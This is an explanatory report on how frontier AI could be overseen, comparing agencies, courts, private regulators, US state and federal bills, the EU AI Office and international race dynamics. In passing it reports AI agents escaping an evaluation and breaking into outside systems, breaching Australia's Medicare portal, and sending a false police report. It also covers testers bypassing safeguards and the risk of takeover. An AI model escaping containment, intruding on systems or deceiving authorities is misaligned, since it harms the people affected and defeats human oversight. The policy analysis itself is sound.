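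Legislatures usually set a goal and let an agency write the detailed rules. One objection is that this weakens democratic control, because voters can remove legislators but not agency officials. A legislature can limit this problem by deciding questions of value itself, such as how much risk is acceptable, and delegating technical questions, such as which test best measures a model's skill in virology. The two kinds of question cannot always be separated. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk requires deciding how much those benefits are worth.

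Under California's frontier AI law, a state department must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. This keeps elected politicians in charge, but updates still have to wait for legislation. If neither a legislature nor an agency updates the rules, the companies will decide in practice what counts as safe, and voters have even less control over companies than over an agency.

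A more practical objection is that agencies can be slow too. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office examined 16 federal rules and found that they had taken about four years on average to complete. An AI agency that worked at that speed would regularly issue rules for obsolete models. Congress could let the agency change technical standards quickly and invite comments afterwards, but Congress would have to grant this power clearly, because US courts stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes in 2024. The need for continuous adjustment therefore supports creating an agency only if the legislature lets the agency act faster than the legislature does.

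### What courts, legislatures and agencies do well

Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), an influential early argument for an AI agency, compares legislatures, agencies and courts. Legislatures have the most democratic legitimacy and can make policy for a whole society, but their members are generalists who must also deal with many other subjects. Agencies can hire specialists, investigate on their own initiative and act before anyone is hurt. Courts are good at establishing what happened in a particular case and compensating the victims. But they must wait for somebody to sue, rely on evidence selected by the opposing sides, and are badly placed to weigh how a decision affects people outside the case.

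Scherer therefore wanted to give each institution the work that suited it. The legislature would set the aims, an agency would certify AI systems as safe, and courts would decide on compensation. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would be strictly liable for any harm, meaning they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Makers of certified systems would have to pay only if they had been negligent. The scheme gives companies a reason to certify their systems without banning uncertified ones. It is weaker against catastrophic risks, because strict liability does little to deter a company that could never pay the damages.

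A lawsuit filed on 12 November 2026 tests how much courts can do alone. Four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) relies on a California statute against unfair business practices. It cites the Medicare breach, a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, and the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement about insurance. The groups also argue that the companies have created a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms the public's health or enjoyment.

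If the groups won, a judge would have to define "development", check whether five very large companies had stopped, and decide when they could start again. The judge could appoint an expert to supervise them, but that would be an improvised oversight body with only one court's authority. The court's order would also bind only the defendants, so DeepSeek and any new American company could continue.

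Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes two other attempts to use the courts. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states want an order preventing the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Both requests require somebody to judge the company's work, and under the second, a court would have to enforce a standard that researchers do not know how to verify.

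Lawsuits can still be useful because courts can force companies to hand over documents and make executives testify, which no journalist can do. After Florida filed its request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. Florida's request may not have caused the pause, since the company was also under pressure over its agents' behaviour.

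In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would set standards for algorithms, require companies to disclose information about them, and decide whether the most dangerous ones could be sold. He worried that leaving this work to the states and existing agencies would produce inconsistent rules and spread scarce expertise too thinly.

Defenders of existing agencies answer that harm depends on how people use a model. A mistake that would be trivial in a poem can be fatal in a prescription, and a medical regulator knows far more about prescriptions than an AI agency would. This is right for most harms from AI, and a new agency that tried to supervise every use would duplicate much of the existing agencies' work.

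The argument for relying on sector regulators is less convincing for the catastrophic risks. The agent that breached the Medicare portal was in internal training and evaluation, so it had no customers and belonged to no regulated sector. The health data held by its target would not have been enough to let a health regulator supervise it. Similarly, a model that helps someone make a pathogen is not a medical product. And if hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on one flawed model, each regulator might see only a minor problem in its own sector.

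It makes sense for existing regulators to oversee uses of AI and for specialists to oversee frontier models. The case for dedicated experts is stronger than the case for a separate agency, because the experts could work within an existing department. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would give the main powers to the Secretary of Commerce. The drawback is that the Commerce Department is also supposed to help American companies sell their products, so it may be reluctant to stop them.

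### How an oversight body could fail

The most familiar danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. This can happen without bribery, because a company has a lot to gain from a favourable rule and can pay people to argue for it full time, while each member of the public has little at stake. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied almost 1,700 comments on proposed US federal rules and found that only comments from businesses influenced the final versions.

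*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who rush to protect the public from AI may therefore expose people to regulatory capture, a less visible and longer-lasting danger.

Research on AI policy suggests that regulatory capture begins long before an agency writes its first rule. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how the industry gains influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (shaping what policymakers discuss), thirteen direct advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of information. The interviews show what experts worry about, but they don't measure how often capture happens. Refusing to create an agency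 does not protect against capture, because companies can also lobby legislatures, and the experts feared that industry influence could lead to weak regulation or none at all.

Political misuse is a separate problem, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how it might arise. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to accept terms allowing the military to use it for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided appeals court upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear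 the case.

The government did all this without an AI regulator, so declining to create one does not prevent political pressure. But losing federal contracts is a much smaller threat than losing permission to train models. A president who controlled that permission could demand almost anything from a company in return. An independent body that had to give evidence for its decisions could make such pressure harder to apply, while an agency under the president's direct control would make it easier.

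A new body might also lack expertise. AI companies pay their best researchers far more than governments do, and an agency that trained good evaluators might lose them within a couple of years. Some evaluators would avoid offending companies that might later hire them. Companies can also overwhelm a small staff with technical documents, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner has called "information capture".

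An incompetent body can be worse than none, because people may rely on it. Suppose a developer's own tests catch half of its dangerous models. A body whose tests independently catch 40% would reduce the undetected share from 50% to 30%. But if the developer tested less carefully because the body was checking too, and its own tests then caught only 10%, the undetected share would rise to 54%. The public would be slightly less safe than with no body, though it would probably feel much safer. The best protection is to keep developers liable after approval, so that they have a reason to keep testing thoroughly.

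Finally, oversight concentrates power. An oversight body with access to every frontier developer's secrets would attract spies. If it could halt any model, it could also determine which company won the AI race, even by mistake.

### Remedies and their side effects

Designers of regulators have tried to prevent many of these failures before, but each common remedy has a cost:

| Remedy | What it helps to prevent | Drawback |
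|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms for leaders | Dismissal for unwelcome findings | A bad leader is hard to remove |
| Funding from fees on developers | Budget cuts by hostile politicians | The body depends on a few companies for money |
| Higher pay | Loss of experts to industry | It costs more, and companies can still outbid it |
| Published reasons | Secret favours and political pressure | Some details would help attackers |
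| Rotation of assessors | Assessors who become too friendly with a company | New assessors know less about its systems |

The drawbacks matter more for frontier AI than for most industries, because it has so few developers. If five companies funded the body equally, each would provide a fifth of its budget. A statute should therefore set the fees by formula, so that no company can bargain over them or threaten to withhold them. Having few developers also makes rotation less effective. After the Enron scandal, Congress made accounting firms change the lead partner on each public company's audit every five years, but a large accounting firm has thousands of partners and clients. An AI assessor might rotate among the same four or five developers for an entire career, and any of them might later hire the assessor.

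A government could pay assessors above its normal scale. US banking regulators already do this for their staff, because Congress wanted them to compete with banks. A government cannot match the largest offers from AI companies, but it can offer access to several developers' models, which no single company can. A waiting period before assessors join a company they have assessed would reduce conflicts of interest, though it would also discourage some people from taking the job.

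A fixed term might not protect the leaders of an independent AI agency in the United States, because that protection depends on the courts. In 2025, the US Supreme Court let President Trump keep two members of federal labour boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals, even though Congress had limited the grounds for removing them.

None of the remedies in the table does much about concentrated power. The usual answer is to divide it, so that one group tests the models, another issues orders, and a court can review those orders quickly. Each division adds delay, which matters most in the emergencies the body exists to handle.

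### Private regulators under a public licence

The main rival design uses markets to avoid some of these problems. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposed that governments set the outcomes they want instead of writing detailed technical rules. Governments would license several private regulators to achieve those outcomes, and each AI company would buy regulatory services from one of them. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) develops the idea and gives an example from banking, in which a government could set targets for consumers' access to credit and let private regulators work out how banks should meet them.

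The private regulators would compete on price and efficiency but, at least in theory, not on safety, because any regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes the government required would lose its licence. They could pay market salaries and adopt new tests without a four-year rulemaking. With several regulators, no single office would control the whole industry, and governments could see which methods worked best.

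Under Ball's voluntary version, developers that accepted oversight by a government-authorised private body would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball adds that such a body could pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

The most reckless developers can decline voluntary oversight. Protecting those who accept it from liability could also give them less reason to look for dangers that the private body had missed, since they might owe nothing if a customer used a certified model to make a weapon. Ball would require developers to meet a heightened standard of care in exchange for this protection, but whether that makes up for the lost liability depends on how well the private body checks them.

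Compulsory markets would close the gap, but companies would still choose their own regulator, which is the central problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A private AI regulator with three clients would have a strong financial reason to keep each one. The government could assign regulators to companies instead, but the regulators would then have less reason to compete.

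In principle, the threat of losing its licence should deter a regulator from being lenient. This works if the government can measure the outcome, as it can with access to credit, but catastrophes are too rare for their absence to show that a regulator is doing its job. If a careless regulator's clients had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, they would still have about a 90% chance of getting through five years without one. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, and it would need its own experts to do so.

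*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a game-theory model to study how governments should pay private regulators. In the model, regulators rewarded only for catching unsafe behaviour have little reason to develop better methods, because companies adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators are looking. The paper recommends paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed a danger they should have caught, which requires the government to check some of the AI models itself.

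Regulatory markets are a way to organise oversight that could reduce the number of experts the government needs and the power any one office holds. They would still require a competent public authority that can inspect models, compare the private regulators and withdraw their licences.

### Which premises carry the argument

The argument depends mainly on two problems. A catastrophe would cost more than a company could pay, and developers control the evidence. Better liability law could reduce the shortfall but not eliminate it, since no company can compensate a million families. Disclosure laws could bring out more evidence, but somebody would still have to check it. Both problems exist however a government designs its regulator, and both are worse for catastrophic risks than for everyday harms.

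The speed of the technology and the limits of other institutions are weaker reasons to create a dedicated body. They show that a government needs specialists who work on frontier models continuously and can revise technical rules quickly. But an existing department could employ those specialists, and a new agency bound by slow procedures would not help.

Whether a new oversight body would be better than none depends almost entirely on its design and powers. A body that receives incident reports and inspects models can do some good even if it is only moderately competent, as long as nobody treats its silence as approval. Its mistakes would mostly waste time and money. A body that can license models or halt their training could prevent much more harm, but it could also approve a dangerous model, protect the largest companies or act on a president's grudges. It therefore needs stronger evidence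 for its decisions, and it needs to publish its reasons and allow rapid challenges in court.

This suggests giving the body powers to gather information first, then adding powers to stop developers as it becomes more competent. But if Christiano is right that there is a high risk of a takeover within three years, a body that spent five years earning public trust would get the power to stop a dangerous model too late. A legislature that takes this risk seriously would need to grant a narrow emergency power at the start, with an expiry date and quick judicial review, before anyone could be sure the body would use it well.

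## What powers national oversight bodies have or would have

Oversight bodies can be compared by what they can do when a developer refuses to cooperate. A body that only advises, or that tests models only with the developer's consent, must accept the refusal. A body with a right to information can penalise a developer for withholding it, but cannot make the developer change anything. A body with binding standards can also require changes to a model or to how the company handles it. The greatest power is to stop a company from training, using or releasing a model.

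In early December 2026, Britain and the United States had national bodies that could advise and test by agreement, but no statute gave them further powers. Three American states had passed laws requiring developers to report. The European Union's AI Office could order a frontier model withdrawn from the European market. Bills before the US Congress would give an American body similar powers. The bills differ mainly over who does the testing and whether a company needs approval before it releases a model.

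### A task force with 120 days

President Trump's Task Force for Super Intelligence, or SI Force, has a 120-day mandate. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science policy office. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 14 October that the senators wanted mandatory federal safety standards and independent testing, including tests of whether a model can escape from the sealed environment in which its developer evaluates it.

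The task force is temporary. Clayton was already its chair in mid-October, so its 120 days will run out by mid-February 2027 unless the president extends them. Four months is too short to recruit specialists, follow a model from training into use, or check a year later whether a company kept its promises. Clayton must also coordinate the country's intelligence agencies, and a president can end or redirect the task force without asking Congress.

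The task force has more influence than its legal position suggests. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that in June the administration had set up only voluntary reviews. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the task force had given frontier developers until the 31st to hire external safety auditors. It also describes a Senate bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

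If that description is right, American companies already seek something like permission, although no statute requires it. The government can press them in other ways, as Anthropic found when it lost federal business. But without a statute, a company that fails to get approval has little to appeal against, and the public has no assurance that officials will still be checking models after February.

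### Testing by consent

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best-resourced government tester of frontier models. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The institute has reported an annual budget of £66 million and a technical staff of more than 100.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. The best models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from less than 9% in late 2023. The testers got around the safeguards of every system they tried, but some safeguards had become much harder to defeat. The time testers needed to find a general way past the protections against biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

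Findings like these give companies a reason to cooperate, since the institute can discover a weakness before an attacker does. But the institute cannot make a company fix it or delay a release to do so. In 2024 the government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but the institute still works by agreement with companies.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work within the Commerce Department. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Using a common method of bypassing safeguards, its testers got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission because the company had published the weights. Consent matters most for models that companies keep private, which now include the most powerful ones.

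CAISI's funding is much less secure than its British counterpart's. Trump's June executive order on AI sought to establish the office, but the office had no funding without congressional approval, according to Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation*. Later that month, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write CAISI into law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must provide the money in a separate law. CAISI had also lost Chris Fall and Paul Christiano by the end of July.

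That month also exposed the limits of voluntary testing, since a body that sees only what a developer offers it may never see the most dangerous experiments. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent that used two models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, escaped from an evaluation and broke into several outside systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified itself five days later. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the evaluation. CAISI had no legal right to inspect the prototype or question the test's setup.

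### The states that collect reports

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

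The office mainly prepares for wildfires, earthquakes and other emergencies. It can pass on a warning quickly, but SB 53 does not authorize it to test or stop a model. Its annual summaries of incidents do not begin until January 2027, so nobody outside government can yet judge how well the system works.

SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal injured nobody, so OpenAI would not have had to report it on that ground. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 27 August. The company emailed the Australian government two weeks after that date.

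New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Because the department has experience examining reluctant companies, the office may do more than receive reports. It will still need to hire people who understand frontier models, and the law does not let it halt a model.

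### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers of these bodies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

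Those duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times the penalties in California or New York.

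The delay to the AI Act mostly affects the requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these requirements to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on those dates in May 2026. The start date of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models did not change.

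It is uncertain how well the AI Office will use its powers. It has reported having more than 125 staff, but many work on research, innovation or other parts of the Act rather than on testing frontier models. It has relied heavily on a voluntary code of practice, which gives developers an accepted way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign.

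The Act also applies mainly to models that developers put on the European market. If an American company trains a model and keeps it for its own researchers in California, the AI Office has little power over it. The office could keep a dangerous product away from European customers, but it could not have prevented the escape from OpenAI's evaluation.

### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would reach internal models as well as released ones. Six representatives, three from each party, sponsored it, with Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan in the lead. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Its July text places developers in three tiers, and companies in a higher tier must also meet the duties of those below it:

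| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model it deploys; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
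| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The bill measures revenue and spending over the previous three years, counting those of a company's affiliates. Because both upper tiers require revenue, a start-up that had spent $10 billion on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would face only the lightest duties. A company aiming directly at superintelligence might fit that description.

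The bill's definition of an incident is broader than California's. It includes loss of control even if nobody is hurt, but does not define "loss of control". The Medicare breach might count if control means being able to steer an agent, but not if losing control means that nobody has a clear way to regain it.

### How licensed verifiers would work

Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor checks annually whether a company followed its own safety framework, while the verifier assesses whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The verifier can see unredacted records at any time.

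A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license verifiers. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, submit a plan of its tests and methods, and explain how those methods will keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary would revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete or it lost its independence.

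The official would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This rule is sensible because it gives verifiers a reason to report weaknesses. But the official can apply it only after discovering that the safeguards were inadequate, which may require the government to test some models itself.

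A developer would still choose and pay its own verifier, which creates the usual risk that the verifier will be lenient. To address this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and an annual report to Congress on verifiers' independence, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

### Benefits that outweigh the risk

The verifier would apply the bill's test, which requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The probabilities it needs are unknown, and even if they were known, the test would often be too lenient.

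Suppose a model will bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 0.5% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes the test. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk would save $25 billion on average, but the test does not require the company to buy it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. Britain's nuclear rules would require it, because its cost is small compared with the gain.

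The test also allows more danger as models become more useful. If the benefits rose to $900 billion, a model with an 8% chance of the same disaster would pass. Congress could fix the first problem by requiring every safeguard that is worth its cost. It could fix the second only by setting a limit on catastrophic risk that applies regardless of the benefits.

### A regulator created in one line

The FRONTIER Act would give the new under secretary almost every duty except issuing emergency orders, which the Secretary of Commerce would do. The under secretary would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license the verifiers, receive incident reports and review the thresholds. But the July text of the bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions, which describes an official "who shall be appointed by the Secretary".

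Critics objected that this would produce a weak regulator. The bill does not set up an office, authorise a budget or grant special power to hire experts. It does not mention CAISI, so the official might have to start from nothing while meeting a 180-day deadline for three sets of rules. Federal rules in the Government Accountability Office's sample took about four years each. The Secretary could also choose the official without the Senate vote that the department's other under secretaries need.

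An earlier draft by the same two lawmakers, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, provided much more. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, it would have written CAISI into law, authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let the centre pay technical experts above the normal government scale. CAISI could also have charged fees to verifiers and large developers. The draft would have protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law, entitling those who suffered retaliation to double back pay. The summary of the July bill lists no such protection.

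The critics are right about the lack of funding. An unfunded office would have trouble checking the verifiers, let alone the models. A company that only just qualifies as very large spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so even $100 million would be only 3% of that. But a budget is easy to add, and the July text was an opening version. Relying on verifiers rather than government testers is harder to reverse, because a government that doesn't test models will not develop the expertise to do so.

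### What Trahan changed in November

In November 2026, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that would create an Office of AI Security led by a Senate-confirmed head. This answers part of the criticism, because senators could question a candidate's competence and industry ties before the candidate took charge. However, confirmation can take months and does not provide funding for staff.

The July revision also changed how the bill treats state laws. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and verification, or incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, even though the bar covers "new" obligations and all three states have already acted. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce laws that apply to everyone. Their attorneys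 general could opt in to receive federal reports and enforce the federal penalties.

This would have replaced working state laws with a federal office that had no authorised budget. The earlier draft also overrode state laws on AI development, but only for three years, so a failed federal system would not have blocked the states indefinitely. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill does not preempt stronger state laws. That makes a weak federal office less dangerous, since states could fill the gaps, though companies would have to follow more than one set of rules.

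The bill has lost some of its bipartisan support because of the revision. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking. The bill is still the least prescriptive of the three main bills, with no binding federal safety standards for the models themselves.

One clause in the July text makes the Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from informal pressure by a task force or the Pentagon. But if the Secretary refused to act, perhaps to avoid slowing American companies, no other agency could restrict the model because of that risk.

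### Government evaluators or a licence to release

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main bills. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of it on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed within about two weeks.

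The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. Developers would be liable if their models harmed other people through actions nobody intended. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. That could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, which no other bill addresses directly.

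Its evaluators would have seen OpenAI's internal prototype, unlike any current American body. But the government would have to compete for them with the companies they were inspecting, and CAISI has struggled to keep its experts. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not begin until July 2028, more than halfway through the three years in which Christiano sees a high risk of a takeover.

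The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced, would require companies to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verifiers to do the testing. The FRONTIER Act allows a company to release its model unless an official stops it, so an understaffed office lets dangerous models through. Schiff's bill protects the public better from a weak regulator, but a staff shortage would be a bigger problem for everyone else because it would delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

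Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory testing in September 2025. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Department of Energy, whose laboratories have supercomputers and expertise in nuclear weapons, would run the tests. A company would have to take part before deploying an advanced system or face fines of at least $1 million a day. At the minimum rate, a year of noncompliance would cost $365 million, which a leading developer could afford. Tech Policy Press reports that Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, from July 2026, would also set up testing before deployment.

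A separate Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable precautions), and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care can adapt to new dangers without new legislation, because courts decide what was reasonable. The blocking power is more important for catastrophic risks, because a duty of care alone would mostly take effect after the damage, when a company might be unable to pay.

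Anthropic circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. A federal law can reduce oversight if it replaces informal powers with narrower formal ones.

### Regulators copied from finance and nuclear power

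Other proposals are modeled on existing regulators. One would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public must generally join and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees its work.

An AI version of FINRA could pay higher salaries than a government department and change its rules faster. Unlike a voluntary code, it could also exclude a company that broke its rules, provided the law required companies to be members to do business. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single one can dominate it, whereas an AI version might have only five. It would therefore need an unusually strong public agency to oversee it.

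Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants an agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission has five members with fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. It licenses nuclear plants before construction and operation, and it keeps its own inspectors at working plants. A similar agency for AI could require a licence before a large training run and place government staff inside the laboratories. The commission had about 2,800 staff in 2024, far more than any AI oversight body.

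The most far-reaching proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A department has more money and political weight than an office inside the Commerce Department, but less independence than a commission, because the president can dismiss its head at any time.

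None of these bills had become law by 6 December 2026. Any that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues report that Democrats will then take control of Congress, which should help Trahan, Schiff and Khanna, but Trump could still veto a bill.

### Who may inspect, order and stop

| Body or proposal | Position on 6 December 2026 | Inspect a model | Order changes | Stop a model |
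|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House task force | Temporary | By agreement | No statutory power | No statutory power |
| UK AI Security Institute | Operating | By agreement | No | No |
| US CAISI | Operating, without secure funding | By agreement, or if the weights are public | No | No |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receiving reports | No | No | No |
| New York's new office | Law takes effect in January 2027 | Receives reports | Limited to the Act's reporting and safety duties | No |
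| EU AI Office | Full powers since August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the European market |
| FRONTIER Act | July text in committee; revised in November | Licensed verifiers | Minimum requirements for safety frameworks | Secretary of Commerce, for a limited time |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators | Yes, through binding standards | Secretary of Commerce |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Independent verifiers | As a condition of approval | Yes, by refusing approval |
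| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced in 2025 | Department of Energy | Must take part in testing | Yes, if the developer refuses testing |

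## International oversight bodies

A national regulator's powers end at the border, but an engineered pathogen would cross it, and an escaped AI agent could too. Australian regulators could not inspect OpenAI, the American company whose agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. In its September 2026 brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that a local failure could spread across countries and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

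If only one country restrains its developers, it may fall behind its rivals and still face whatever they build. Supporters of an international body therefore want several countries to accept the same limits at once, with somebody to check that they comply.

### Why two countries might race when neither wants to

Suppose countries A and B each choose between restraining their AI developers and letting them race. These invented numbers show how good each result would be, with A's payoff first:

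| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

A and B both do best if both hold back, because racing risks a disaster that would hurt them both. But if A expects B to race, A should race too, for a payoff of 4 instead of 0. A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If neither can check on the other, they may well race even though both would prefer not to.

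*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this situation a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing no matter what the other does. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma and finds that the United States and China would end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

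The two games in the table differ only in what a country gains by racing while its rival holds back. If that gain were 12 instead of 8, each country would race whatever it expected the other to do. Inspection could still make restraint the better choice. If inspectors catch a cheating country early enough for its rival to start racing again, the cheating country gets 4 instead of 12. Cheating is then worse than restraint, on average, once the chance of being caught is more than one in four.

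Two countries' incentives to race or pause depend on how dangerous their leaders think AI is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If leaders care much more about losing the race than about a catastrophe, both countries race. If they fear catastrophe enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. In some cases between these two, both want a joint pause but neither wants to pause alone.

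Roussel and colleagues concede that room for a pause is limited now, but think it is growing as experts and the public become more worried. However, opinion polls are weak evidence of what presidents believe. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

### Four jobs and their precedents

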